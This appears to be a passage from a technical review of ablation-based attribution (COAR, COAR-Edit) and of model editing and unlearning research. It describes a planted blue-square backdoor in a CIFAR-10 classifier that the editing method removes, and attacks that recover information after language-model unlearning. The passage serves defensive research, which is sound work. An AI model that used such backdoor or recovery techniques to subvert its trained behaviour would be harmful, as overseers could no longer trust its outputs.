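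Another difficulty is that later components can compensate for a missing one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) examines this in a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small. Three attention heads (the units that move information between words) help the model complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Ablating all three lowers the model's margin for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Ablating the three heads together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

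Gong and colleagues prove that measuring components one at a time in the intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. Their method first removes the main heads, then ranks the others by how much their importance grows. It ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for removing heads one at a time. However, it requires knowing the main heads in advance.

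The proof does not cover COAR, which ablates components jointly. But its random sets would rarely include the right combination. If the components were attention heads and α were 5%, all three main heads would be ablated together in about one in 8,000 sets, or 12 or 13 in a sample of 100,000.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that ablation wakes up dormant backups. They argue that the compensating parts are already at work in the intact model, pushing against the signal in proportion to its strength, and that removing the signal releases this pressure. They test the idea with statements that a model has to judge true or false. If λ measures how much of the original signal remains, the contribution of a later unit r is

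E(λ) = own + γλ

At λ = 1 the signal is intact, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it is what the opposite statement would produce. If γ is negative, r is a counterweight. Of 81 units in four language models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at values in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance. The researchers selected the units for their connection to words about truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold for other units.

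In their equation, zeroing a component sets λ to whatever value zero represents for that component and prompt, which is generally not 0. COAR's ablations may therefore disturb one component much more than another. The equation also implies that r contributes own + γ when the earlier signal is intact but only own when the signal is neutral. No single score for r can be right in both cases, so a linear formula can only average over them. The same is true if Gong and colleagues are right about dormant backups.

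### Interactions between components

Interaction terms could be added to the formula, but even the 2,306 filters of the smallest network form about 2.7 million pairs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of measurements by assuming that only a few interactions matter, and applies this to words, sentences and image patches in a model's input. In "Her acting never fails to impress", for example, a linear method credits "never" and "fails" separately with positive sentiment, while SPEX detects that they matter as a pair.

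Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, extended this work to model components. Their method fits decision trees to the outputs and extracts the important interactions from the trees. It needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX. They ablated random sets of attention heads in the 32-layer language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, working on three layers at a time, and measured the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about American history. The model kept more of its accuracy when they used ProxySPEX to choose which heads to prune than when they used linear regression. Interactions accounted for a larger share of the effect in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

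This is good evidence that components interact, but it does not measure how much COAR loses by ignoring interactions. Butler and colleagues predicted accuracy over a set of questions, while COAR predicts the margin on one example. They also removed about half the heads in the chosen layers, while COAR usually removes 5% or 10% of much smaller units, so interactions should matter less for COAR. Shah and colleagues suggest trying decision trees or other nonlinear models, since the fall in accuracy at larger ablation fractions may come from effects that a linear formula cannot represent.

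*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies the linear method to another target, the steps of a language model's written reasoning. It alters the steps many times and fits a regression to the resulting changes in the model's output probabilities.

### Whether filters and weight rows are the right units

COAR's scores are only as meaningful as the components they describe. Shah and colleagues examined the images on which individual ResNet-50 filters scored highest. For some filters, these images shared a clear theme, such as purple flowers, watch faces or glass-shaped objects, while for others they fell into unrelated groups. One explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so a single unit takes part in several unrelated computations.

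*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) argues that a network's mechanisms do not generally line up with neurons, attention heads or layers, and proposes learning the components from the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a later version of this method to a language model with 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into simple pieces that add up to the original. Training favours pieces such that, for any given input, only a few matter and the rest can be removed in any combination without changing the output. Many of the resulting pieces in the attention layers span several heads, so treating each head as a unit would have split them up.

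An analyst could use learned pieces as COAR's components instead of filters or weight rows. If the pieces worked as intended, most of their scores on any one input would be close to zero, which would make the scores easier to read. A poor choice of components does not make COAR's predictions wrong. A filter that takes part in five computations still has a measurable effect on the output, but an analyst cannot tell from its score which of the five was responsible.

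Bushnaq and colleagues also use a stricter test than COAR's. Besides random ablations, they search for the combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces that do the most damage when removed. Shah and colleagues report correlations averaged over random sets, and a formula that works well on random sets can still fail on a deliberately chosen one.

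## COAR-Edit: changing predictions by switching off chosen parts

A COAR score predicts how ablating a given component will change one output. Model editing is the reverse problem of finding the components whose ablation would produce a desired change. Shah and colleagues developed COAR-Edit, which uses the scores to find these components. It involves no further training and uses at most a few dozen example images.

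### Choosing what to ablate

The editor starts with two groups of examples. *Target examples* are those whose outputs should change, such as photos of one class. *Reference examples* are those whose outputs should stay the same, such as random photos from the whole dataset. With f(z, C′) as before, and f(z, ∅) for the margin of the intact network, ablating C′ is an (ε, δ)-*effective edit* if

average over reference examples of | f(z, C′) − f(z, ∅) | ≤ ε

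average over target examples of | f(z, C′) − f(z, ∅) | ≥ δ

A good edit has a small ε and a large δ, the reverse of their roles in ModelDiff's definition. The averages cover the whole populations that the examples come from, so an edit that works only on the chosen photos doesn't satisfy the definition. The definition uses absolute values, so an edit can satisfy it by making the target outputs either better or worse. The last step of the procedure determines the direction of the change.

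Trying every set of components is impossible, since a network with 22,720 filters has about two trillion sets of three. COAR-Edit ranks components individually instead:

1. Compute COAR scores for every target and reference example.
2. For each component, compare its scores on the two groups with a two-sample t-statistic.
3. To raise the target outputs, ablate the k components with the lowest t. To lower them, ablate the k with the highest t.

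The statistic is

t = (μ_T − μ_R) / √( σ_T² / n_T + σ_R² / n_R )

where μ, σ² and n are the mean of the component's scores, their variance and the number of examples, for the target group (T) and the reference group (R).

Suppose a filter's scores average −0.30 over 10 target photos, with variance 0.04, and 0 over 50 reference photos, with variance 0.09. Ablating the filter should raise the target margins by 0.30 on average and leave the average reference margin unchanged. The denominator of the t-statistic is √(0.04/10 + 0.09/50) ≈ 0.076, so t ≈ −0.30/0.076 ≈ −3.9.

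The statistic serves here to rank filters, not to test for significance. Even if none of the 22,720 filters affected the two groups differently, roughly ten would score −3.9 or lower by chance. The statistic also measures only the difference between the groups. A filter averaging 0 on the target photos and +0.30 on the reference photos would get the same t, but ablating it would harm predictions on the reference photos without improving those on the targets. The main safeguard is that the editor chooses k by testing different values on validation data.

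### Five kinds of edit

Shah and colleagues tried the procedure on five tasks, one of them with two datasets.

| Task | Network | Components ablated | Result on targets | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one ImageNet error | ResNet-50 | 3 of 22,720 in the example shown | "Keyboard" becomes "ballpoint pen" | Median accuracy loss of at most 0.2 points across all such edits |
| Forget "chain-link fence" | ResNet-50 | 8 of 22,720 | 66% to 20% | Overall accuracy steady |
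| Worst group, Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 210 of 22,720 | 64% to 83% | Average accuracy no lower |
| Worst group, CelebA | ResNet-50 | 26 of 22,720 | 47% to 85% | Test accuracy down 5%, from 96% |
| Planted trigger, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 25 of 2,344 | 37% to 84% | 89% to 88% without the trigger |
| Misleading text in images | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 300 of 82,944 | Synthetic: 51% to 89%; real: 54% to 86% | Accuracy on clean images steady |

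To correct a single error, COAR-Edit uses the misclassified photo as the target group and 50 random photos as the reference group. It could fix every misclassified photo in the ImageNet validation set, with a separate edit for each. The median edit lowered validation accuracy from 75.36% to 75.18%, a net loss of about 90 correct predictions among 50,000 photos, so this is a poor way to repair errors. The edits do show fine control, though. In the "ballpoint pen" example, the photos whose margins changed most, in either direction, contained similar objects, while unaffected photos looked different. Across all the corrections, more than a quarter of the ablated filters came from three layers near the output.

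The edit for chain-link fences also worked on other kinds of images. Accuracy on fences fell from 54.9% to 27.5% on a dataset of sketches, and from 70.3% to 42.9% on a dataset with unusual settings and styles. Average accuracy over all classes did not change on either dataset.

In the two worst-group tasks, the network had learned a shortcut that fails for a minority of images. On Waterbirds, the shortcut is the background, and the worst group is water birds on land. ModelDiff had found reliance on yellow patches and human faces in the same dataset. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, the task is to recognise blond hair. The network used gender as a clue and did badly on blond men. Shah and colleagues describe the gains as comparable to those from specialised training methods, but they do not show those methods' results alongside their own.

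In the CIFAR-10 task, half of the airplane photos in the training set were given a small blue square in one corner. Adding the square to test photos then made the network call many of them airplanes. COAR-Edit compared the same photos with and without the square. After the edit, the correlation between the photos' margins with and without the square rose from 0.41 to 0.92, so the network's behaviour on individual photos recovered along with its accuracy.

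The image-and-text model CLIP has a similar weakness. It may label a household object a taxi if someone puts the word "taxi" on it. The researchers chose the components using synthetic text pasted onto photos, and the edit also worked on photos of objects with real labels attached. Of the five tasks, this one gives the best evidence that an edit removed a general tendency rather than a reaction to particular pictures, although the dataset has only 180 images.

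The published paper is inconsistent about how many examples some of these edits used. For CLIP, the main text gives 15 pairs and the appendix gives 25. For the blue square, the description of the experiment gives five pairs, but the details later in the appendix mention ten examples and then "these two examples". The preprint gives ten pairs. For Waterbirds, the main text gives 20 examples from each group, while the appendix gives 10 from the worst group and 10 from the others. The numbers are small in every version, so the claim that COAR-Edit needs few examples still holds.

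### Missing comparisons

Neither the preprint nor the ICML version reports edits guided by leave-one-out or gradient scores. COAR predicted the effects of large random ablations much better than these baselines, but most of the edits are far smaller. An eight-filter edit removes 0.04% of the ResNet-50's filters, while the COAR scores come from networks missing 5% of them. Leave-one-out removes one filter at a time from an intact network, which is closer to what the edits do, so it might do as well as COAR or better here. The edits do add to the earlier accuracy tests by showing that scores fitted on networks missing many filters still rank filters usefully in nearly intact ones.

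COAR-Edit also depends on knowing the problem in advance. For Waterbirds and CelebA, Shah and colleagues chose k by tracking worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires group labels for that set but not for the training set. Removing the blue square required photos with the square, so the method can remove a known backdoor but would not discover one. The method avoids training but still takes a lot of compute. Scoring 60 photos with 100,000 ablated networks takes six million runs, about as many as five passes through the ImageNet training set.

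The forgetting was only partial. After the edit, the network still classified one in five fences correctly, while random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would get one in a thousand. The lower accuracy also doesn't prove that the network lost the information it needs to recognise fences. Earlier layers might still distinguish them from other objects, in which case a little retraining could restore the network's accuracy on fences. The paper does not test this.

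In the preprint, Shah and colleagues say that ablation is probably not the most effective way to edit a model. They wanted to find out whether COAR scores are useful in practice and whether large models can be edited without gradients. They suggest combining the scores with fine-tuning to make edits more precise.

### Does finding the place help to change it?

Many editing methods assume that it helps to find where a model stores information before changing it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. To locate a fact such as "Paris is in France", they used *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. It adds noise to "Paris", then measures how much the probability of "France" recovers when the original activations are restored in a few neighbouring layers.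 They then used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of a single layer, to replace the fact with a false one.

Edits did not reliably work better at layers where restoring activations helped more, as they should have if location mattered. At layer 6, which ROME uses by default, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

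There was little variance to explain, since ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving 41.5% unexplained, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest this is because an edit in one layer can override information that the model accumulates in others.

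Shah and colleagues read the results of their own five tasks as evidence that localization can help with editing. They also cite a controlled study by Ting-Yun Chang and colleagues, who planted text in known neurons and found that localization methods could recover it. Shah and colleagues propose that localization helps when the method captures real causal effects and the edit is not too difficult.

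Both results can hold because the two papers relate locating to editing differently. Causal tracing finds where information about a fact passes through the model, while ROME writes a new answer into the weights. Hase and colleagues conclude that these are different questions. In COAR-Edit, the score predicts the effect of an ablation and the edit is itself an ablation, so accurate predictions should almost guarantee that the edit works. The five tasks are good evidence that the scores are useful for choosing ablations, but they don't establish that the same filters would be the best ones to fine-tune.

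An edit's success also depends on how much freedom the edit has. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) studied a method that makes the answers of a seven-billion-parameter language model more truthful. The method picks the 16 of 1,024 attention heads whose activations best separate true from false answers, and adds a fixed vector to each one's output. This edit worked far better on the chosen heads than on random ones. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for a given set of heads, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to fine-tuning the whole model. Five of 24 single heads picked at random were enough on their own.

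The success of an ablation depends on which components are chosen, because nothing else can be adjusted. An optimised edit also adjusts thousands of numbers, so it can succeed almost anywhere. ROME is closer to an optimised edit, and *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) gives some further support for this reading, because its experiments found that ROME lost only a little performance without its localization step. The subject of the edit may also matter. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that most editing research concerns facts, which leaves open whether that research's findings about location apply to other kinds of learning.

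### Language models: skills and unlearning

All five of COAR-Edit's tasks involve images, but similar regressions now guide ablations in language models. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) switch off random sets of attention heads and fit a linear formula that predicts the model's accuracy on a set of questions. They add an L1 penalty because they assume that only a few heads matter for a given skill. This lets them find those heads with up to 50 times fewer evaluations than a search that removes heads one at a time.

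In Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, zeroing five heads reduced performance on a target skill such as arithmetic by up to 60%, with little effect on unrelated tasks. These heads are necessary for the skill but not sufficient, since a model did poorly when it kept them but lost most of the others. Some other heads mattered for many tasks, so ablating them would make a bad edit. Bair and colleagues damage a skill to find which parts of the network it depends on, whereas unlearning aims to remove the skill reliably.

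The best fraction of components to ablate may depend on their type. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) fits a linear regression to 10,000 random ablations per example, each removing 75% of the attention heads, a far larger share than in COAR's main experiments.

Unlearning has a stricter aim than most editing, which is to remove information, such as a person's phone number, so that nobody can recover it. An edit that only overrides the answer leaves the original information in the network. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) therefore proposes changing the layers that look up a fact rather than the later ones that extract the answer, since an attacker might find another way to extract it. By this reasoning, ablating filters near the output, as COAR-Edit often did when correcting single errors, would be a poor way to remove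 information from a network.

Several unlearning methods compare what a model should forget with what it should keep, much as COAR-Edit compares target and reference examples. One of them, CLUE, finds separate circuits for the two sets, according to *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026). It is hard to check whether such methods find the right parts of a model, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact. Using one attribution method to grade another would only measure whether they agree.

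Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoid this problem by choosing the location beforehand. They further trained two language models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on text that included details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let the text about each group change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then tried to remove the details about three groups with existing unlearning methods while keeping those about the other three.

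The leading methods did well on tests of the models' answers, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the information back. When Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple gradient-based method the correct location, it erased the information thoroughly and withstood the attacks. So knowing the right location can help unlearning a great deal, but current methods are bad at finding it.

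The planted weights are an easy case for a method that is given their locations, since ordinary training does not confine a person's details to a separate 5% of the weights. COAR-Edit, in the form Shah and colleagues used, would also fail on them. Because the weights are scattered at random, a row of 4,000 eligible weights would contain about 200 from each group, and switching off the row would damage all six groups.
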